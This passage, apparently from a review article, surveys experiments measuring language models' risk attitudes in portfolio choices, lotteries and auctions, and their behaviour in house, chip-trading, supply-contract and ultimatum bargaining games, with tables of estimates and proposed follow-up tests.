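| Ministral 3 8B | 0.011 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.009 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.008 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
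| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.005 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.004 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.004 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.003 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.64 |

These differences are large enough to change decisions. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. A model chooses the safer portfolio if its β is above about 0.0057. The first four models in the table would therefore choose the safer portfolio, and the other eight would choose the riskier one.

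### Reordering, extra options and rewording

When one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk, every model favored it, and preference cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) were rare. But most models strongly favored one label when both portfolios were identical. Among the seven open-weight models, position alone also determined 14% of choices that traded return against risk and 42% of choices between portfolios of nearly equal utility. Buchanan and Foster corrected for this bias by presenting every pair in both orders and averaging.

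Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others also changed how strongly models favored one of the original two. For this test, the index in the table exaggerates some differences between models, because it measures changes in odds and some models give much more extreme odds than others. Gemma 4's score of 0.12 corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds, but changing one portfolio's return by only two percentage points has about the same effect. Llama 3.1 8B has the best score, yet its shift is equivalent to a change of four or five points in return.

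Rewording the question is a harder test of the estimates of β. Buchanan and Foster repeated the experiment on the open-weight models, presenting the question as a compact table and in slightly different sentences.

| Model | β, standard prompt | β, compact table | β, reworded sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
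| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |

Llama 3.1 8B went from the second most cautious of these models to almost risk-neutral when the same numbers appeared in a table, while Gemma 4's estimate barely changed. Ranking models from a single prompt can therefore be misleading, especially for small models. Letting models reason before answering lowered β for Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral, raised it for Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 8B, and increased the position bias in all four.

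### Installing a risk attitude

Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen β. For each pair of portfolios in the training data, they calculated how strongly a decision-maker with that β would favor A over B, and adjusted the model's weights until its scores for A and B differed by the same amount. They added penalties for favoring a label or reacting to a worse third option.

On new pairs of portfolios, the version trained toward β = 0.0001 had an estimated β of 0.000087, and the one trained toward 0.0045 had an estimated β of 0.00456. Both estimates are more than three standard errors from their targets, so the differences are probably not due to chance, but they are too small to matter in practice. Training also nearly eliminated the position bias. However, the more cautious version reacted more to a worse third portfolio than the original model did (0.80 on the index,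 down from 0.92).

This is useful for a firm that wants to control how an agent picks portfolios. It does not show that the agent acquired a general attitude to risk, because all the test questions had the same form as the training questions. The agent may have learned a formula for scoring pairs of returns and standard deviations, which would not help it in an auction.

### Lotteries and newer models

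*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-mini, with 1,307 people who had answered lottery questions in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing. In one Sydney question, people chose between a sure 8 and an even chance of 20 or 0.5. The gamble pays 10.25 on average, and only someone with a risk-aversion coefficient r above about 0.33 should take the sure 8. Both models chose more cautiously than the people did, but o1-mini was closer to them. Prompts in Chinese moved the models further from people's answers than prompts in English did, even though Chinese was closer to the everyday language of the people in Hong Kong and Nanjing.

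These models answered as survey respondents of a given age, gender, education, income and city. Their cautious choices may therefore be predictions of what such people would choose, rather than what the models would choose without an assigned role. The prompt also included an instruction to weigh expected income against "potential risks", which could have encouraged caution.

Newer models are much closer to risk neutrality when a gamble is simple and the stakes are small. In November 2026, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*) gave models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The tokens were points with no stated value. Because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens, a risk-neutral model could have a measured certainty equivalent of about 9.5 instead of 10. GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent was 7.57 (an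 r of about 0.29), GPT-5.1's was 9.29 and GPT-5.6's was 9.49.

Mikaelson and colleagues think the newer models are more risk-neutral because they calculate expected value more often. The older models came closer to neutrality when they could write out their reasoning or when all the sure amounts appeared together, which suggests that some of their apparent caution came from not finishing the calculation. The choices of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed across dozens of rewordings, as expected if they were calculating. Claude Opus 5 was less consistent, and its certainty equivalent differed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or separately.

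*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found a similar divide among 20 models. Reasoning models chose more rationally than conversational models and, unlike them, were not affected by the order of options or by whether the prompt described gains or losses. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a key difference.

A model that makes near-neutral choices over tokens may not be risk-neutral elsewhere. Mikaelson and colleagues also offered models a gamble with equal chances of paying half or one and a half times an average payoff, which they raised from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the average payoff to avoid the gamble. Claude Sonnet 5 would give up 10% at $10 and 24% at $10 million. Two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed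 close to risk-neutral throughout.

No single coefficient of relative risk aversion, r, can describe GPT-5.6 Sol's choices. Under the utility function x^(1−r), an agent with a fixed r values a lottery at the same percentage of its expected payoff when every payoff is multiplied by the same amount. The model's implied r instead rose from zero to about 0.6 as payoffs grew. An auction with values up to $49 is at the low end of the payoffs tested, so the model's choices in a lottery over millions would be a poor guide to its bids in the auction.

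Some models are also more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves. In the token gamble, Claude Opus 5 had a certainty equivalent of 9.10 when choosing for itself and 7.98 when choosing for a human. The figure for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 9.60 to 7.76, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was the same in both cases. A test in which the model plays for itself may therefore understate how cautiously some models would bid for a client.

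### When the goal is left open

The auction experiments usually told agents to maximize expected profit, while Buchanan and Foster asked only which portfolio the model preferred. A model can therefore be cautious in the portfolio task and risk-neutral in the auctions without being inconsistent. For example, GPT-5-mini's near-perfect first-price bids show that it could follow the profit instruction in that auction, but they don't show how it would bid without a stated goal.

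Mikaelson and colleagues provide some direct evidence that stating a goal affects models' answers. In some realistic scenarios where models had been cautious, such as a decision about farm policy, most of the instability in their answers came from adding an instruction to maximize a named quantity.

Models' answers to investment questions may also reflect considerations that don't arise in an auction. In one scenario, the model managed a teachers' pension fund and chose between a steady return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which were close to neutral in most other scenarios, were strongly risk-averse here. Claude Opus 5 calculated that the gamble had the higher expected return but chose the steady return, explaining that a shortfall could cut pensions. That may not be the real reason, but ordinary financial advice favors caution with retirement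 savings, and such advice could also explain some of the risk aversion that Buchanan and Foster measured.

Even taken at face value, the portfolio estimates predict almost no overbidding in small auctions. If the portfolio is worth $10,000, GPT-4o's β of 0.007 implies a coefficient of absolute risk aversion, A, of about 0.00014 per dollar. In a first-price auction with three bidders, that much risk aversion would raise the equilibrium bid of a bidder who values the item at $30 by less than a cent. If GPT-4o kept to its average markdown at that value, it bid more than $4 above the risk-neutral benchmark of $20. GPT-4o looks cautious in both settings, but no single utility function over money plausibly explains both results.

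A weaker link is still possible, in which models that choose more cautious portfolios than other models also overbid more. The published results are not enough to test this, because GPT-4o is the only model in both Buchanan and Foster's experiment and the auctions described earlier.

### Do attitudes carry over between tasks?

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min et al., 2026) provides the best evidence of a general risk attitude. Six models flew a simulated drone, prioritized patients and allocated investments. In each task, the model first rated the danger and then chose how much risk to take, so the researchers could partly separate its caution from its assessment of the danger.

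Five of the six models kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks, none of which had an opponent. The sixth, Grok 4, was the least cautious in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Across all six models, the rank correlation between the drone task and each of the others was only 0.33, which is not statistically significant in so small a sample. Sun and colleagues obtained the perfect agreement among five models by leaving out the one that did not fit.

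Models also have stable styles when they play against opponents. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em. At tables made up of copies of one model, GPT-5.4 voluntarily put money into about 45% of hands, while the three most cautious models did so in 18–23%. The models ranked in largely the same order when different models shared a table. But a model may enter many hands because it is risk-seeking or because it overrates its cards, and the paper does not report a lottery measure that could help distinguish these explanations.

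Research on preferences other than risk attitudes gives reason to doubt that models' test answers predict how they play games. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three open-weight models 15 tests (ten established, five new) of concern for others and for the environment, and had them play three games about shared resources. The models gave roughly equal weight to their own payoff and their partner's in the tests, but almost no weight to the partner's in the games. Wrong guesses about the partner are an unlikely explanation, because the prompt specified exactly how the partner would behave.

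Preferences estimated from one game helped predict choices in another. If risk attitudes work the same way, an r fitted to one auction format would predict bids in a second format better than an r fitted to lotteries. But GPT-4o used nearly identical markdowns in different auctions, and a shared habit like this can also make choices in one game predict choices in another.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models are motivated by outcomes they rank highly. Seven models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and rankings fitted to these choices predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition in which winning would bring about an outcome they had ranked high or low.

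Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were told to try hard, the judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time. A coherent ranking of outcomes therefore need not affect how well a model works. This is only indirect evidence about bidding, because a bid, unlike the quality of an essay, is a choice between outcomes, so a risk attitude could guide bids without making a model work harder.

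### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test of whether risk attitudes in lotteries carry over to auctions would give the same versions of many models both tasks, with the same stakes, beneficiary and amount of reasoning allowed. Half the prompts in each task would ask for the highest expected profit, and the other half would leave the goal open. With only 12 models, a correlation between the two tasks would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so 30 or more models would be better, preferably from many developers.

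The lotteries should match the auction as closely as possible. An agent could first choose from a list showing each bid's chance of winning and the profit from a win, then bid against computer rivals that produce the same chances, and finally bid against other agents. If the agent's caution disappears between the first step and the second, its risk attitude does not carry over to the auction even when the gambles are the same. If its caution changes only at the third step, its beliefs about its rivals are the more likely cause.

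Fine-tuning would allow a stronger test, because it changes the attitude directly. Researchers could train two copies of a model on dollar lotteries, one to r = 0 and the other to r = 0.5, and then enter both in auctions they had never seen. If the trained attitude carried over and the copies understood the rules, they should bid as follows on a $30 item:

| Auction | Copy trained to r = 0 | Copy trained to r = 0.5 |
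|---|---|---|
| First-price, three bidders | $20.00 | $24.00 |
| First-price, five bidders | $24.00 | $26.67 |
| Second-price | $30.00 | $30.00 |

The second-price auction tests what the cautious copy learned in training. If the copy bids less there, as older models did when prompted to be risk-averse, it has probably learned to spend less rather than to avoid risk.

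## Bargaining games: offers, concessions and missed deals

Language-model agents often make generous offers when they bargain, and newer models rarely miss a profitable deal. Both patterns could reflect risk aversion, since a cautious bargainer gives up some profit for a better chance of agreement. But agents have also signed contracts that lose money when they could have refused at no cost or risk, which caution cannot explain. They may instead aim for equal splits because they follow a fairness norm, or they may tend to give way to the other side. They may also misjudge what the other side will accept or what a contract is worth.

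Many of these experiments pair two copies of one model, which helps to test for risk aversion. If both sides have the same risk-aversion parameter r, Nash's bargaining solution gives each half the surplus, whatever r is. So when copies of one model keep agreeing on a price that favors one side, the cause must be something that differs between buyer and seller.

### Haggling over a house

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house listed at $240,000. The buyer would pay at most $235,000 and the seller would take no less than $225,000, and neither knew the other's limit. Each model played 100 negotiations against a copy of itself, either in free text or by exchanging numbers only. The human results used for comparison came from an earlier experiment with the same house.

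The study fitted a curve to each side's offers,

y = d + b · tanh(ax − c),

where x is the turn and y the offer. The curve is flat, then steep, then flat again. Its center d is the "anchor", a sets how quickly the offers change and b is half the distance they cover. Burstiness is a times b, after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1, and it measures the fastest rate of concession. The rigidity index is

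1 − 1.32/(|a|T),

where T is the number of turns and 1.32/|a| is the length of the steep part. A value near 1 means that the concessions came in one short burst. The table gives median prices, with the concession measures for free text.

| Pair | Price, free text | Price, numbers only | Burstiness, buyer / seller | Rigidity, buyer / seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 | 0.39 / 0.51 | 0.64 / 0.72 |
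| GPT-4.1 nano | $228,500 | $228,000 | 0.29 / 0.49 | 0.39 / 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 | 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.11 / 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0.18 / 0.47 | 0.01 / 0.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0.27 / 0.51 | 0.22 / 0.74 |

People split the $10,000 surplus evenly, while two of the models gave all of it to the buyer. Removing the free text changed prices by $500 at most, so persuasive language was not the main cause of this difference.

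In free text, every model's buyer had an anchor of $225,000, and the sellers' anchors were between $226,500 and $228,000. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues also describe the anchor as the opening offer, but that cannot be true for the human pairs, because their buyers had a higher anchor ($230,500) than their sellers ($229,500). The negotiations lasted only five or six turns, which is little data for fitting a curve with four parameters.

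The rigidity index is also easy to misread. GPT-4.1 mini's buyer has an index near zero, which the study interprets as over-compliance. But a buyer whose offers barely move also gets a low index, because its curve has no short steep part. This buyer's offers centered on $225,000 and it paid $225,000, the best price it could get, so the seller conceded everything.

Agreeableness and poor inference fit the seller's behavior better than fear of losing the deal or fairness norms. Fear doesn't explain it, because a sale at $225,000, her minimum price, leaves her no better off than no sale, so even an extremely cautious seller should hold out for more. Fairness norms would lead to $230,000. Sellers often revealed their minimum early, against instructions, and may have treated it as a target. Pairing the seller with a program that makes fixed offers regardless of her messages would help distinguish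 agreeableness from poor inference. If she still lowered her price to her minimum without any pressure, it would be more likely that she misunderstood what a minimum price is for.

The study then gave one or both sides a good or bad alternative to the deal, with little or much time pressure. A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one. With full details of the house, GPT-4.1 mini's median price was $232,500 in both cases, and o4-mini's was $226,300 with a strong seller and $235,000 with a weak one. Leaving out the details of the house and neighborhood cut GPT-4.1 mini's price to $225,000 in all six scenarios, a larger change than bargaining power made to that model's price. An agent with a settled attitude to risk would respond to the alternatives, because they change how much it loses if the deal fails.

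### Similar gains from different offers

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 paid people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a Bayesian program in a game where groups of three traded colored chips. Each group had only one kind of player. Everyone valued a green chip at 50 cents, but each player had private values, between 10 cents and $1, for the other colors. Each player proposed three trades, which the other two could accept or decline. The Bayesian program kept a probability for each possible set of the other players' values, ruled out sets that conflicted with past decisions, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain.

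No equilibrium is known for this game, so the benchmark is the largest total gain that leaves nobody worse off, computed with everyone's values known. The Bayesian programs achieved 74–80% of that gain, depending on the number of colors. With three colors, GPT-4o achieved 62% and people 59%. Gemini achieved 42–45% across the three versions of the game.

GPT-4o and people reached similar totals but bargained differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they requested. The language models sometimes offered up to five chips for one, and their proposals usually gained them little and more often led to a loss. Other copies of the same model accepted most of these offers. The Bayesian programs asked for more chips than they gave and were often refused, but still gained the most.

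A player can profit from a trade even when it gives more chips than it receives. For example, giving three chips worth 20 cents each for one worth 90 cents earns 30 cents. Risk aversion also predicts proposals with small gains, since they are more likely to be accepted. It does not predict proposals that lose money, because a refused offer uses up only a turn. A cautious player would prefer that to a losing trade, unless the trade sets up a better one later.

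Qian and colleagues suggest three possible causes: training on cooperative dialogues, a tendency toward risk-averse responses, and a learned dislike of unequal outcomes. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these causes, but telling the players each other's values would help. Fair-minded agents should then equalize the gains, agents that had only misjudged their rivals should ask for more, and agreeable agents should keep giving too much. Qian and colleagues also tried two newer models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but neither model could reliably propose valid trades.

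### A supply contract with an equilibrium benchmark

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) provides an equilibrium for judging what each agent should have done in a contract negotiation between a manufacturer and a retailer. The house and chip experiments have no such benchmark. The manufacturer makes goods for $30 each, and the retailer resells them for $60. They negotiate an order quantity and a total payment. The retailer knows whether demand averages 80 units or 40, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. The manufacturer knows only that the two averages are equally likely.

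An extra unit costs $30 to make and brings in $60 if it sells, so the best order is the quantity that demand exceeds half the time. That is 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. If demand is normally distributed, these orders give an expected surplus of about $2,161 and $961, respectively.

The two sides take turns making offers for up to ten rounds. Each has a discount factor, known to both, that shrinks its profit with every round of delay. If demand were also known, a player should offer the other side exactly what it would get by refusing and making the next offer itself. With no fixed last round, the opener's share would be

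(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂),

where δ₁ is the opener's discount factor and δ₂ the other side's. With a buyer at 0.4 and a seller at 0.9, the buyer would get 16% of the surplus if she opened and 6% if the seller did. As in repeated pricing with known responses, risk aversion would not change these shares if utility depended on discounted profit.

Private demand complicates this, because a high-demand buyer would like to pretend to have low demand and pay less. Liang and Xu therefore use a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which every offer is a best reply given the player's beliefs, and those beliefs follow from the offers made so far. They build on a 2015 supply-chain model by Feng and co-authors (not the group that ran the reserve-price experiment).

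When the buyer opens, high-demand and low-demand buyers make different offers, and the seller accepts at once. When the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in the second round. The benchmark therefore averages 1.25 rounds.

Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 2,160 negotiations between copies of the same model. The prompts gave the payoff formulas, probabilities and discount factors but did not suggest a strategy. The top tier was GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max; the middle tier was GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B; and the lowest tier was GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-14B.

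| | Agreement | Rounds | Surplus before discounting | Surplus after discounting | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |
| Top tier | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Middle tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Lowest tier | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |

Missed deals wasted only 1.1% of the possible surplus, but delay wasted between 21% and 34%, depending on the discount factors. Speed mattered so much that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model in the lowest tier, kept 79.3% of the surplus after discounting, while Qwen3-Max, the slowest model, kept 50.8%.

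### Why the agents take so long

The agents took more than twice as long as the benchmark to settle, and the most capable ones took longest. Agents that were averse to losing a deal, or simply inclined to agree, would be expected to settle early.

Poor inference explains part of the delay. Sellers who made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, almost exactly midway between the best order sizes for high-demand and low-demand buyers. An order of 60 produces about 83% of the possible surplus with a high-demand buyer and 62% with a low-demand one, so the two sides needed more rounds to correct the quantity. Giving GPT-5.2 more reasoning effort shortened its negotiations without changing how the surplus was split.

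Some of the delay was profitable for the agent that caused it. When GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini, the talks lasted 2.46 rounds and the seller earned $931. With the roles reversed, they lasted 2.03 rounds and the seller earned $680. The 1.25-round benchmark also assumes that the other side plays the equilibrium strategy. If the other side opens with a poor offer instead, the best reply may well be to refuse it and wait.

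The order quantities offer a separate test of risk aversion. As in the stock-ordering task described earlier, a cautious buyer should order less than the best amount whether demand is high or low. Buyers who opened asked for 77.8 units when demand was high, slightly below the best amount of 80, but 41.6 when it was low, slightly above the best amount of 40. Both orders were too close to the middle, which fits a pull toward average demand better than caution.

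### Contracts that lose money

In 19.2% of the lowest tier's negotiations, one side accepted a contract with a negative expected profit. Agents had instructions in their prompt to reject such contracts, and walking away guaranteed a profit of zero. A risk-averse agent has even more reason than a risk-neutral one to refuse a gamble that loses money on average.

The failures were concentrated in the two models that do not reason before answering, GPT-4o mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model in the same tier, had a failure rate of 2.9%. In 79% of the bad contracts, the buyer lost by paying more than its expected revenue. The buyer's calculation is harder because it has to average over uncertain demand, while the seller only compares the payment with a known cost.

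This pattern suggests miscalculation more than agreeableness, though Liang and Xu note that an agent may also fail to check its limit or ignore the instruction. This could be tested by showing the same model the finished contract outside the negotiation and asking for its expected profit. If the model computes a loss there but signed anyway, it gave in to its counterpart.

### Who gets the surplus

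Agents respond to the discount factors in the right direction but too weakly. When the buyer was less patient than the seller (a discount factor of 0.4 against 0.9), it should have received about 13% of the surplus but received 40%. With the discount factors reversed, it should have received 91% but received 71%.

Either a fairness norm or a failure to work out what a discount factor implies would pull shares toward half in this way. Differences between companies' models weaken the fairness explanation. Buyers received an average of 40% when both sides ran on OpenAI models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. When two copies of Qwen3-Max bargained with each other, the buyer received 91%.

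Risk aversion seems to explain little of the buyer's advantage. The buyer takes on the demand risk, so a risk-averse buyer would need compensation, as in Roth and Rothblum's analysis of risky agreements. But with the best order, her revenue has a standard deviation of only about $350. If her absolute risk aversion were A = 0.0001 per dollar, close to the figure implied by GPT-4o's portfolio choices on $10,000, she would need about $6 extra. Risk aversion also wouldn't explain why the OpenAI pairs favored the seller, who bears no demand risk.

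The share of the surplus a model gets when bargaining with a copy of itself does not predict its share against other models. Gemini 3 Pro split the surplus almost evenly with itself, but against the other two top models it took 67% as buyer and 48% as seller. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% when selling to top models. Gemini 3 Pro's first offers claimed 82–92% of the surplus. If high opening demands cause these differences, assigning every model the same opening offer should shrink them.

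Limiting agents to numeric offers, without messages, lowered the agreement rate from 98.9% to 96.4% and slightly increased the delay. The ranking of the three companies stayed the same, so polite or forceful language does not fully explain their differences. Messages still affected some models. For example, GPT-5-mini's buyers received 42% of the surplus with messages and 51% without.

### Instructions about patience

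A firm can tell its agent to be more or less patient than the firm really is. Both agents see the stated discount factors, so in theory a buyer who appears more patient should get a better price. Liang and Xu set one side's stated factor at 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9, kept the other side's at 0.9, and calculated profits using the firm's true cost of delay.

When the true discount factor was 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers if the prompt stated that value. As buyers, five of the nine did better when the prompt stated a lower factor. With a stated factor of 0.7, GPT-4o mini's average profit as a buyer rose by $278 and GPT-5-mini's by $234. A less patient agent probably settles sooner, and the time it saves can be worth more than the price it gives up. When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did best as sellers if the prompt stated 0.9.

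These gains come from the best of three settings, chosen after the results were known, so luck inflates them somewhat, although tests that reshuffled the settings still found real differences (p < 0.001). The design explains only 15% of the variation in buyers' shares, and the stated discount factors account for 90% of that explained portion.

The delay also occurs without discounting. When every mention of discounting was removed, the average negotiation lengthened from 3.39 rounds to 4.02, and the surplus before discounting stayed about the same.

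### Bargaining against a fixed program

When two language models negotiate, either one may be responsible for a bad result. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced one side with a program whose price limit, urgency and style they knew, so they could compute a near-optimal strategy against it. Thirteen models each played 1,800 price negotiations, a third of which had no price acceptable to both sides.

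| Agent | Deals reached when possible | Average share of surplus | Share when it reached a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% | 61.1% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 36.3% |
| Rule that concedes 30% of the remaining distance each time | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |

Current models rarely miss a possible deal, and almost none agreed to an impossible one. They differ mainly in the prices they negotiate. Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, reached slightly more deals than Claude Opus 4.6 but on much worse terms. A player choosing between these two strategies would prefer Doubao's results only if she were so risk-averse (r of about 0.98) that she would take a tiny fraction of a cent over a coin toss for $10 or nothing. More plausibly, Doubao underestimated how much it could ask for.

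GPT-4o mini reached fewer deals than the simple rule and got worse terms in the deals it made. A risk-averse negotiator accepts a worse price for a better chance of agreement, so risk aversion cannot explain losing on both. No single value of r fits the model's results across experiments either. As a seller, it gave away the entire surplus on the house, but in the consumer-market experiment described below, it had the highest profit rate per sale and a low rate of completed deals.

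The program also gave the clearest test of agreeableness. In some negotiations, the friendly, neutral or hostile tone of its messages reflected its true bargaining style, and in others the tone carried little information. The tone never affected the price the program had already chosen. All 13 models earned less when the tone was informative, even though extra information should help or at least do no harm. The loss ranged from 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points of the surplus and was statistically significant for nine models. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the models conceding too much to a warm counterpart and reacting badly to pressure. The loss is small compared with the gap between these models and the near-optimal strategy, which earned about 30% more than Claude Opus 4.6.

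Some of that gap could reflect caution. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities for the program's hidden traits closed only 1% of it, while revealing the traits themselves closed all of it. A risk-averse agent would concede too much under uncertainty and stop once the uncertainty was gone. But certainty also helps a risk-neutral agent, and the model may not have known how to turn probabilities into a price. As with bids, giving the model a menu of prices and the chance that each would be accepted would help separate caution from poor inference.

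Errors in the experimenters' software can also make completed deals look like missed ones. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 free-form negotiations with each of two models. After they corrected errors in how their program detected agreement, one model's success rate was about 97%, much higher than first measured, and the other's was 93%. Both reached 100% when the agents had to use a fixed format for offers and acceptances. With 30 trials per model, that improvement amounts to one or two negotiations each.

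### When a larger budget raises the price

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3 and DeepSeek-R1, negotiated over cars, electronics and houses with real retail prices. GPT-4o estimated the sellers' wholesale costs. Buyers had a spending limit and were told to get the lowest possible price and reject anything over that limit. Sellers were told to maximize profit and never sell below cost.

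For an item that retails at $1,000 and costs the seller $800, the five budgets would be $1,200, $1,000, $900, $800 and $640. At the lowest budget no acceptable deal exists, so not agreeing is the right result.

Weaker models often broke their price limits. Qwen2.5-7B's buyers went over budget in 11.8% of cases, and its sellers went below cost in 7.9%. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 6.3% and 5.8%. Stronger models made these mistakes less often. DeepSeek-R1's buyers went over budget in 1.7% of cases, and o4-mini's sellers sometimes went below cost when facing a buyer with the lowest budget. Since a seller can walk away, accepting a certain loss suggests a failure to check the limit or a habit of giving in, rather than caution or fairness. Some weaker models' buyers instead held out too long and kept bargaining through all 30 rounds, even after the seller had named a final price.

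Buyers also obtained smaller discounts when they had more to spend. The average price reduction was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. This departs from quasilinear play, in which a budget only rules out prices the buyer cannot pay. A quasilinear buyer who would settle for $950 with a budget of $1,000 has no reason to pay more if the budget rises to $1,200.

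The nine points overstate the departure, however. A buyer with $900 who respects her limit can only complete deals at a discount of 10% or more, while one with $1,000 can also buy at full price. Low budgets therefore produce large discounts even if the buyer bargains the same way. Budgets of $1,000 and $1,200 are a fairer comparison because both allow every price up to retail. Several models with the larger budget paid more than the retail price, which is the evidence for a departure in that comparison. In conversations that Zhu, Sun and colleagues examined, the seller often asked for the budget early, the buyer revealed it, and the seller raised the price to match.

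Three mechanisms could produce this. First, the buyer may behave like the wealthy bidder with square-root utility of money, for whom each dollar matters less. Second, it may treat the budget as the item's value, since the prompt gives no other value. A quasilinear buyer that did this and split the surplus evenly would pay $900 with a budget of $1,000 and $1,000 with a budget of $1,200. Third, the budget may not affect the buyer's preferences, and the seller may charge more after learning it.

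To separate these two explanations, an experimenter could state the item's value and the budget as different numbers and filter the buyer's messages to hide the budget from the seller. If the price still rose with the budget, a wealth effect would be more likely. If it rose only when the buyer could disclose the budget, the cause would be what the buyer reveals.

### Ultimatum offers

In the ultimatum game, a proposer makes a single offer to divide a sum, and the responder either accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money would accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer almost nothing. People offer slightly more than 40% on average, and the most common offer is half.

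*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) tested six models with sums from $10 to $10,000 and also asked each model for the smallest share it would accept.

| Model | Average offer | Change in offer per tenfold increase in the sum | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | none detected | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +5.7 points | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | −5.1 points | 16.5% |
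| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −9.3 points | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5.5 points | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −13.2 points | 36.3% |

Offers above half are the strangest result. In the first version of their paper, Araujo and Uhlig called these offers altruistic and suggested that training models to be helpful might be the cause. The models' explanations mostly mentioned the danger of rejection, and in a revised abstract Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the generous offers reflect that risk.

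Risk aversion can justify such offers only if the proposer is pessimistic about what the responder will accept. If the responder's minimum is equally likely to be any share from 0% to 100%, a risk-neutral proposer offers half and a risk-averse one with r = 0.53 offers 68%. But if the responder always accepts half, offering more only gives money away. As responders, Llama 3.2 and Mistral accepted less than half on average, so risk aversion would justify their offers only if they expected others to be much more demanding than themselves.

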